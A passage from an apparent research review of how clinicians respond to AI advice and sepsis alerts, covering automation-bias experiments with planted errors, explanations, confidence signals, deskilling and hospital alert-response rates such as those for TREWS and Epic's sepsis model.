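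The first group of physicians also rated the AI's reliability and answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Neither their ratings nor their answers significantly predicted how closely their treatment followed the label. If that holds more widely, a hospital can't identify the doctors most likely to follow a bad score by asking them how much they trust AI.

### Changing an estimate without changing a decision

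A prediction can change a doctor's beliefs without changing her actions. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 US oncologists descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated each patient's survival and decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss plans for future care. They then saw a survival prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

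The predictions were accurate because the researchers had based them on a published prognostic index. The share of oncologists' estimates within a third of the index's figure rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Yet only 0.7% of palliative care recommendations and 1.3% of care planning recommendations changed. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have held to their first decisions, or that the predictions didn't change the estimated risk enough for them to act differently.

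The experiment with oncologists did not test wrong predictions, so it can't show whether a bad score would have misled them. It does suggest one reason decisions moved so much more in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. Those physicians saw the label before deciding and had little other information, whereas the oncologists had a case history and had made a decision before they saw the score.

Staff can also follow a useful score too rarely. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* describes a live randomized trial in which a risk score helped ambulance dispatchers choose which low-priority patient to serve first. The paper estimates that the benefit would have been larger if the dispatchers had always followed the score.

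### Planted errors in mammograms and chatbots

The effects in imaging look much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

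The main evidence on chatbots is a randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which were unaltered for half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted them, NEJM Clinician reports. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

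Three physicians who did not know participants' groups scored the answers on the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group without planted errors and 73.3% in the group with them, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The drop on the altered cases was probably larger, because the second group's averages include three cases without planted errors.

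### What counts as automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of false information in general. A doctor who received a mislabeled blood result would also reason worse, and few people would call that automation bias. To show that the machine mattered, the researchers would have needed a group of physicians given the same errors by a person.

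An earlier experiment, by Gaube and colleagues in 2021, made that comparison by giving physicians the same wrong advice and attributing it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, which supports the objection. He takes the similarity as a sign of how clinicians use advice when they are uncertain.

The dispute is partly about how to define automation bias. If it means following automated advice against other evidence, the term fits what Qazi and colleagues found, provided that the written cases contained enough evidence to expose the errors. If it means trusting a machine more than a person, their trial can't show it, and the 2021 experiment gives little reason to expect it. The difference matters to a hospital choosing a remedy, because warning doctors that computers are fallible may do little good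 if they would have deferred just as readily to a confident colleague. But a faulty model can affect more patients than one mistaken colleague usually does, because it can repeat the same mistake for every similar patient in the hospital.

Another difficulty is that a reasonable doctor will sometimes follow wrong advice. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and the doctor can't tell when it is wrong, following the advice every time may be her best policy. To show that she was biased when she followed wrong advice, a researcher has to show that the doctor had enough evidence to recognize the error and gave that evidence too little weight.

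### The mistakes doctors would have made anyway

Qazi et al. and Dratsch et al. both compared how doctors performed with wrong advice and with right advice. Neither comparison shows how the same doctors would have performed without advice, so some of the gap may come from losing the help of good advice rather than from the harm of bad advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) supplies this missing baseline. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant followed the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant generated diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor.

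The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (56.9%). The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40.4%). The doctor cannot have been following the AI in those 19. A hard case can lead both to the same wrong diagnosis. So can a doctor's failure to ask an important question, because the assistant's only information about the case came from the conversation.

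Doctors agreed with wrong advice 57% of the time when they saw it. The hidden suggestions provide a baseline, which suggests that doctors' decisions would have matched the wrong advice about 40% of the time anyway. Without that baseline, a reader might blame the AI for all of the agreement. The difference, about 17 percentage points, was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Its 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8, so the results are compatible with no effect and with a large one.

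The same counts show no sign that the doctors were more receptive to good suggestions than to bad ones, though the numbers are small. When the assistant was right, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%), compared with 47 of 73 (64%) when it was hidden. Showing the suggestion thus raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong.

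The doctors still did better with the assistant overall. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The gain came from the harder cases, while accuracy fell by about eight percentage points in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat that pattern as tentative, partly because they measured a case's difficulty by how often unaided doctors got it wrong. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the case could look harder than it was and the assistant more helpful. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

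A small 2026 experiment reported by Sánchez also had an unaided baseline, this time for problems the AI failed to flag. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers readers miss in ordinary screening. But it does show that a lack of prompts can mislead a specialist who would otherwise have found the problem. A sepsis model that fails to alert might have the same effect, although ward doctors don't search each patient for sepsis the way radiologists search each image for cancer.

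### Doctors who refused

An experiment much closer to sepsis care had a more encouraging result. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. In it, 38 intensive care doctors were asked to assess six patients with sepsis and prescribe fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctors then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, and for two of the six patients these doses were dangerous.

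The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior doctor's opinion.

Several features of the experiment made the AI's unsafe doses easier to refuse. The doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. The doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own dose before seeing the AI's, they were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. A busy doctor who has not seen the patient has much less basis for rejecting a score that is moderately too high.

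Doctors who reject a recommendation may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far doctors moved from their own dose toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two doses. That share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably have protected the patient.

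In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop a dangerous dose let it go ahead after she spoke. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a doctor on a real ward may have to resist both an alert and a colleague who believes it.

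### Frequent errors and invented patients

These experiments planted errors at high rates: 12 in 40 for the radiologists, three in six for the physicians with ChatGPT, and two in six in the mock ward. Sánchez notes that the mammography rate is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm that advice does in routine screening.

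The number of mistakes depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often doctors follow it when it is. If the 17-point difference in the Madrid experiment is real, doctors would adopt about six extra wrong suggestions per 100 consultations when the AI is wrong in 36% of them, as it was there, and fewer than one when it is wrong in 5%. But the difference might itself change with the error rate, because doctors may trust an AI more if it is seldom wrong and may grow suspicious during an experiment in which it is often wrong. An experiment with a high error rate can therefore make doctors look either more or less credulous than they are at work.

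False sepsis alerts are common in practice too. Clinicians who get sepsis alerts every day have seen far more false alarms than the radiologists had after ten correct suggestions in a row, and may have learned to discount the alerts. The mammography percentages may therefore not apply to a hospital ward.

With invented patients, researchers can decide what is true and assign wrong advice at random, so if decisions then differ, the advice caused the difference. The effect of advice is much harder to establish on a ward, where the sickest patients tend to get both the highest scores and the most treatment. But participants know that carelessness won't harm an invented patient, so clinicians may act differently in real use. In a trial of a chatbot that supported referrals to specialists, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between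 the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who did not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

Written cases also remove much of what a clinician could use to overrule a score. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study could not examine anyone, talk to a nurse or find a loose pain pump, so their results are most relevant to a doctor like Hannah Weir, who has to answer an alert from two floors away with little more than the score. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study could examine a mannequin and read a chart, and they refused most of the dangerous advice, but that advice was also far easier to recognize as wrong. None of these experiments combined a plausible but mistaken sepsis alert with a bedside finding that explained it away, so they don't show how often clinicians would use such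 a finding to overrule the alert.

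## What helps or hinders clinicians in rejecting bad advice?

Most proposed remedies change when a clinician sees a recommendation or what she sees next to it. The best known is to add an explanation of the recommendation. If a clinician can see what led to a model's answer, she should notice when the reasons are bad and ignore the answer. Regulators have called for explanations partly for this reason.

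### Explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They did two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations, which showed the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

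Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Without explanations, that is about one extra wrong answer in the nine judgments each clinician made with the biased model. Explanations seemed to reduce the loss by 2.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the true reduction were 7.2 points, the favorable end of the confidence interval, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

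Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that her team had expected participants to notice. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have, a mistake that a false sepsis alert can also lead to. The participants treat patients rather than read X-rays for a living, so specialists might have made better use of the explanations. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw its explanations. The added gain from the explanations was not significant.

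A written explanation takes less effort to interpret than a highlighted image. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions and predictions from a model that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a paragraph of reasoning from a language model. A separate group of 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous.

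In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if they saw written reasoning. Physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu attributes this to expertise, since experts can check an explanation against what they already know.

The physicians' steady accuracy is weaker evidence that they resisted bad advice than it seems. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Each of them saw two or three cases with a wrong prediction, and at that rate would have got about 0.3 of those cases right unaided, so bad advice could lower their accuracy by almost nothing. A physician who swapped her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected. The lay participants started at 69.7%, so their accuracy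 could drop much more. A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

The written reasoning did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasoning and 0.08 with no AI. A doctor who can tell when she is unsure is more likely to ask a colleague, a benefit that a count of right diagnoses doesn't capture. Written reasoning raised overall accuracy by 17.7 points, against 25.8 for the bare prediction, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not significant.

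*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from a study that gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

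Their figures for wrong answers don't support that conclusion. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists' diagnosis matched its answer in 30.4% of assessments with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% with a diagnosis alone. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), but the benefit to radiologists persisted after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

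Radiologists were worst at rejecting wrong advice when the AI gave a ranked list of diagnoses, matching its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of assessments. This is surprising, because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Part of the difference between formats may come from which cases the model got wrong, since it was wrong on seven of the 20 cases with the ranked list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with the reasoning.

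Few experiments have tested explanations of a risk score. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) report a study close to such a test in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians assessed patients with and without a system that charts each patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and writes a recommendation. With the system, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, but they were about as accurate as without it. The study was too small to rule out a modest change in accuracy. Still, clinicians who become more confident without becoming more accurate could find it harder to reject a wrong score.

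An explanation of a risk score can list only the information the model used, and the best reasons to overrule a score are often facts the model lacked. If Hannah Weir's alert had listed "fast pulse" as the main factor, it would not have helped her find out about the loose pain pump.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal indicates how likely advice is to be wrong, whereas an explanation leaves the clinician to work that out. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Half of the physicians could consult only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage confidence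 rating with a traffic light.

Three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation, and their ratings determined the color of the light. Under the rules that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were completely confident, and orange otherwise.

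The physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All 72 physicians had trained in using AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors misled physicians despite similar training, so the signals seem to add something that training doesn't. However, the score covers all six cases, and some of the gain may have come from better use of the correct recommendations. Because the physicians saw both signals together, the overall result can't show which one worked.

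A traffic light is also automated advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red is deferring to three other models, which is fine as long as those models catch the error. They may catch planted errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share, and a green light on a shared mistake could make the physician less likely to question it.

The same problem would arise if a hospital checked its sepsis model with a second model trained on the same records, because neither would have information about the pain pump. A warning about the inputs might help more, such as a notice that the latest blood count is missing or that the vital signs are six hours old. The general accuracy figure is easy to copy, and Stanford's banner already shows something similar by giving a 1 in 5 chance.

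### Judging before or after the AI

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up closer to that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who commits to a view before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two, and a disagreement gives her a reason to re-examine the case.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing 70 US physicians an AI's analysis before or after they had worked through a case themselves. The AI was a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss cases with them. The group that saw its analysis from the start scored 85% on average. The other group scored 75% using ordinary references, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. The physicians who saw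 the AI's analysis first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This is poor evidence on rejecting bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%, higher than either group. When the AI is usually better than the doctor, making doctors defer to it will tend to raise their scores. In the group that answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's opinion and fell in 12. An effective safeguard would have helped in those 12 cases.

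Everett and colleagues also found a drawback to letting the physician go first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when it worked from the case alone. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not fully prevent this. The second opinion lost some of its independence, as a sepsis score does when the model uses the doctor's own orders.

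Xu and colleagues also varied the order, and their cases included wrong predictions. They called a physician deferential if she was right only on cases the AI also got right. In most comparisons, more physicians were deferential when the AI went first. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, occurred when the explanation was written reasoning, but the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of order and explanation, so that increase amounts to about four people. Final accuracy did not differ by order. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, suggests having users commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers other possibilities.

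In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, intensive care doctors chose their own dose before seeing the AI's, and they refused most of the dangerous doses it suggested. No comparison group saw the AI's dose first, so the order may not be why they refused.

Predictive alerts make it hard for clinicians to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. A doctor can diagnose a skin condition before she opens the AI's answer, but a sepsis alert reaches her because the score is already high, so she learns the AI's assessment as soon as the alert arrives. Hiding the number would help only a little. A hospital could instead have nurses record how worried they are about each patient during routine checks, before any alert. The doctor would then have a judgment that the score had not influenced, though it would be the nurse's rather than her own.

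### Time pressure and experience

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate by eye the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI's estimates came from a working system, so the errors in them were realistic.

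The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. That figure includes estimates where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. But some experts would probably have changed their answers even without AI, and the study had no second unassisted round to measure this.

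To measure smaller shifts, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. In this example she has crossed the 25% line, which is a mistake if the true figure is 22% and a correction if it is 35%. Giving advice some weight is therefore not a bias in itself. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway toward independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54.

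In the tissue experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. They gave it more weight under time pressure than without it. Time pressure did not make them switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Outside medicine, some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it. A hurried doctor on a ward also loses the chance to gather new evidence. The experiment could not test this because everything the experts needed was in the image.

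More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. In Zhu and colleagues' study, senior clinicians examined the data behind the predictions more actively than juniors did, and took slightly longer. But experience is far from complete protection, since wrong suggestions also misled the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. Relying less on an AI also has a drawback, because a senior doctor who discounts every alert will reject the correct ones too.

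Xu and colleagues found that the physicians they classed as deferential had been less accurate on their own, which would mean that the doctors who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But this result follows partly from how they defined deference, because a physician who knows little dermatology will usually be wrong when the AI is wrong, whether or not she followed it.

### Repeated use and loss of skill

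These experiments mostly lasted a session or two, but a ward doctor may work with the same model for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they use a tool repeatedly. Users may grow too trusting, tire of the alerts or gradually learn when the tool is right, so a trial that averages over these changes can give a wrong estimate of the tool's effect.

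Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects by comparing people with different histories. The accuracy figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Used the tool for the past year? | Has the tool today? | Accuracy today |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | No | 65% |

The tool immediately adds ten points (80 minus 70). Habituation then removes four of those points (76 minus 80), leaving an overall benefit of six. The last row shows that doctors who lose the tool after a year do five points worse than doctors who never had it (65 minus 70), which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. A hospital that compared only the first and third rows would find the tool useful but miss the loss of skill.

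That loss matters for overrides because a doctor who rejects bad advice has to rely on her own judgment. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that when doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterward, a fall of about a fifth.

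The result could have other explanations, because the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier or chosen different kinds of patients for examination without AI. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing and says it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. A stronger replication would use the design Wang and Baiocchi propose, which randomizes when doctors gain and lose the tool and keeps some doctors with it or without it throughout.

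Even if the loss of skill is real, patients may be better off when the AI is on. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The lost skill would hurt patients mainly when the system is unavailable or misses something.

The colonoscopy result applies only loosely to risk scores. An endoscopist and the AI continuously search the same picture of the bowel, so she can easily leave some of the searching to it. Ward staff still examine patients, take vital signs and read laboratory results for many reasons besides sepsis. They also get constant practice at judging false alarms. But if they come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, they get less practice at finding the septic patients the model misses. If long use of a sepsis model weakens any skill, it is most likely to be the ability to find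 these patients.

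## How often are alerts acted on, dismissed or ignored in hospitals?

Every participant in an experiment has to respond to the advice, but hospital staff can leave an alert unopened, and the software can record whether they open it. One of the most detailed records comes from TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning sepsis model that Johns Hopkins introduced in five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C., area.

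### TREWS

The sepsis alert system TREWS marks a patient with an icon in the patient list and doesn't interrupt anyone's work. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who opens the alert sees the main factors behind it and enters whether the patient has sepsis. Between April 2018 and March 2020, the system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of those with sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

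Clinicians therefore answered nearly every alert and rejected most of them. The table compares their answers with the results when researchers later applied a definition of sepsis to the records. The rounded figures were calculated from the published percentages.

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
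| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

About 27% of the evaluated patients had sepsis, including 51% of those whose alert a clinician confirmed and 13% of those whose alert a clinician dismissed. The clinicians' judgments therefore added information to the score. The comparison probably overstates how well they identified sepsis, because the definition of sepsis relied partly on orders that clinicians often place after confirming an alert.

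The clinicians also dismissed about 2,200 alerts on patients with sepsis. Researchers looked more closely at 2,463 alerts on septic patients who had an evaluation within three hours and later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). Dismissals were more likely when the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill, and during the evening and night shifts. Four days of antibiotics suggests that someone eventually became convinced of an infection, but the evidence may not have been there when the alert arrived, so some of the 712 dismissals may have been reasonable.

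Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had had many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which looks like alert fatigue.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital where TREWS had replaced a simple rule-based alert. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it repeatedly prompted for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the chart. At the clinicians' request, the developers had set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so that staff could check the alert at the bedside. That probably made the alerts easier to believe but gave staff less warning. The doctors said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with the system, though one clinician had seen people follow a tool's instructions and stop assessing patients.

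### Prompt confirmation and survival

Another analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for presentation and severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies that about 14% of these patients died, compared with about 18% of the others.

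This comparison can't show that the alert saved lives, because all 6,877 patients had one. The "others" were patients whose alert a clinician had dismissed, answered late or never answered. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, adds that the two groups may have differed in other ways, because clinicians' responses were not randomized.

Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have died less often simply because more of them were clear cases. Suppose that, however clinicians respond to the alert, 12% of patients with clear signs of sepsis die and 20% of those with unclear signs die. If 70% of the promptly confirmed patients have clear signs and only 30% of the others do, mortality is 14.4% in the first group and 17.6% in the second. These invented figures reproduce almost the whole gap even though confirmation saves no one. The researchers' adjustment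 would remove such a difference only to the extent that the records show how clear each case was.

Staffing could have a similar effect. Clinicians evaluated more alerts promptly on the day shift. A ward with enough staff to answer an alert quickly can probably also give drugs sooner and notice a falling blood pressure earlier, so its patients might do better even without TREWS.

There is some evidence that the alerts helped. The median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician promptly confirmed the alert, and earlier antibiotics are the most obvious way for a sepsis alert to save lives. But a clinician who already suspected sepsis would also confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly. On the other hand, a doctor who saw the icon and started treatment without filling in the TREWS page counted as not having confirmed the alert, which may have made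 the difference look smaller. To measure the alerts' own effect, the hospitals would have needed similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden. Henry, co-author Suchi Saria and the university are entitled to revenue under a license agreement with Bayesian Health, a company Saria founded.

### The 13% figure

Few alert systems have as high a response rate as TREWS. Henry and colleagues write that users typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to the alerts.

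Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, a much lower rate than at Johns Hopkins. The essay cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), but that article is the Yale New Haven comparison of six deterioration scores, and its main text gives no acknowledgment rate for sepsis alerts.

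AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) does include the number. Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven and a co-author of the article, said that the Epic model had issued more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of them. Johnson was in a position to know, so the figure is probably right. However, AgileMD sells eCART, the rival score that Yale adopted, and its recap doesn't explain what counted as an acknowledgment.

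AgileMD contrasts Yale's 13% with eCART, for which nurses completed a sepsis screen, an assessment of their own worry or both for more than 90% of patients with raised scores. The 13% is a share of alerts, while the 90% is a share of patients. If one patient sets off eight alerts and a nurse responds only to the first, she has acknowledged 12.5% of the alerts but attended to 100% of the flagged patients. TREWS's 89% also counts each hospital visit once. Yale's 13% is a sign of far too many alerts, but it doesn't mean that staff overlooked 87% of the flagged patients. Yale also tracks whether nurses complete the eCART steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

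A high acknowledgment rate can be equally misleading. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* describes a rule-based alert on an obstetric unit where nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts. In 52% of cases they chose "MD aware, ongoing treatment," so about half the alerts concerned a problem the doctor already knew about. In another 28% they chose "Will notify MD," which records only that they intended to tell the doctor.

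### Use that falls during a shift

Doctors may also stop using a tool they have no complaint about. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yet the share of doctors using it fell from 68% to 30% over the trial, and each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

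Yesil plausibly attributes the fall within shifts to fatigue, but doctors may also face fewer decisions that call for advice late in a shift. The decline over four weeks could have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off. Doctors choose when to open SHAKED, so its figures apply only loosely to alerts that appear automatically.

### Reading an override rate

An override rate of 5% may mean that a hospital's alerts are excellent or that its clinicians do whatever the alerts call for. The design of the screen can also keep the rate low. A health system's award application, published by the health information technology association HIMSS (2024), describes an alert that requires a lactate test for patients at very high risk of sepsis. The order is already selected, so the clinician only has to click "accept." To refuse, she must choose a button labeled "Cancelling order, disregard protocol."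 Few clinicians would want that phrase beside their name in the record, even if they had a good reason to skip the test.

High override rates are also hard to interpret, because they don't show which alerts clinicians dismissed. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. It also describes a medical center where reviewers judged 92% of alerts clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 92 of 100 alerts could have dismissed only the 92 insignificant ones, or 84 of those and all eight significant ones.

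Doctors sometimes override an alert to get more information before acting, rather than to reject it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of the 742 overrides (88%), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Getting more information first is often the sensible response to a sepsis alert too.

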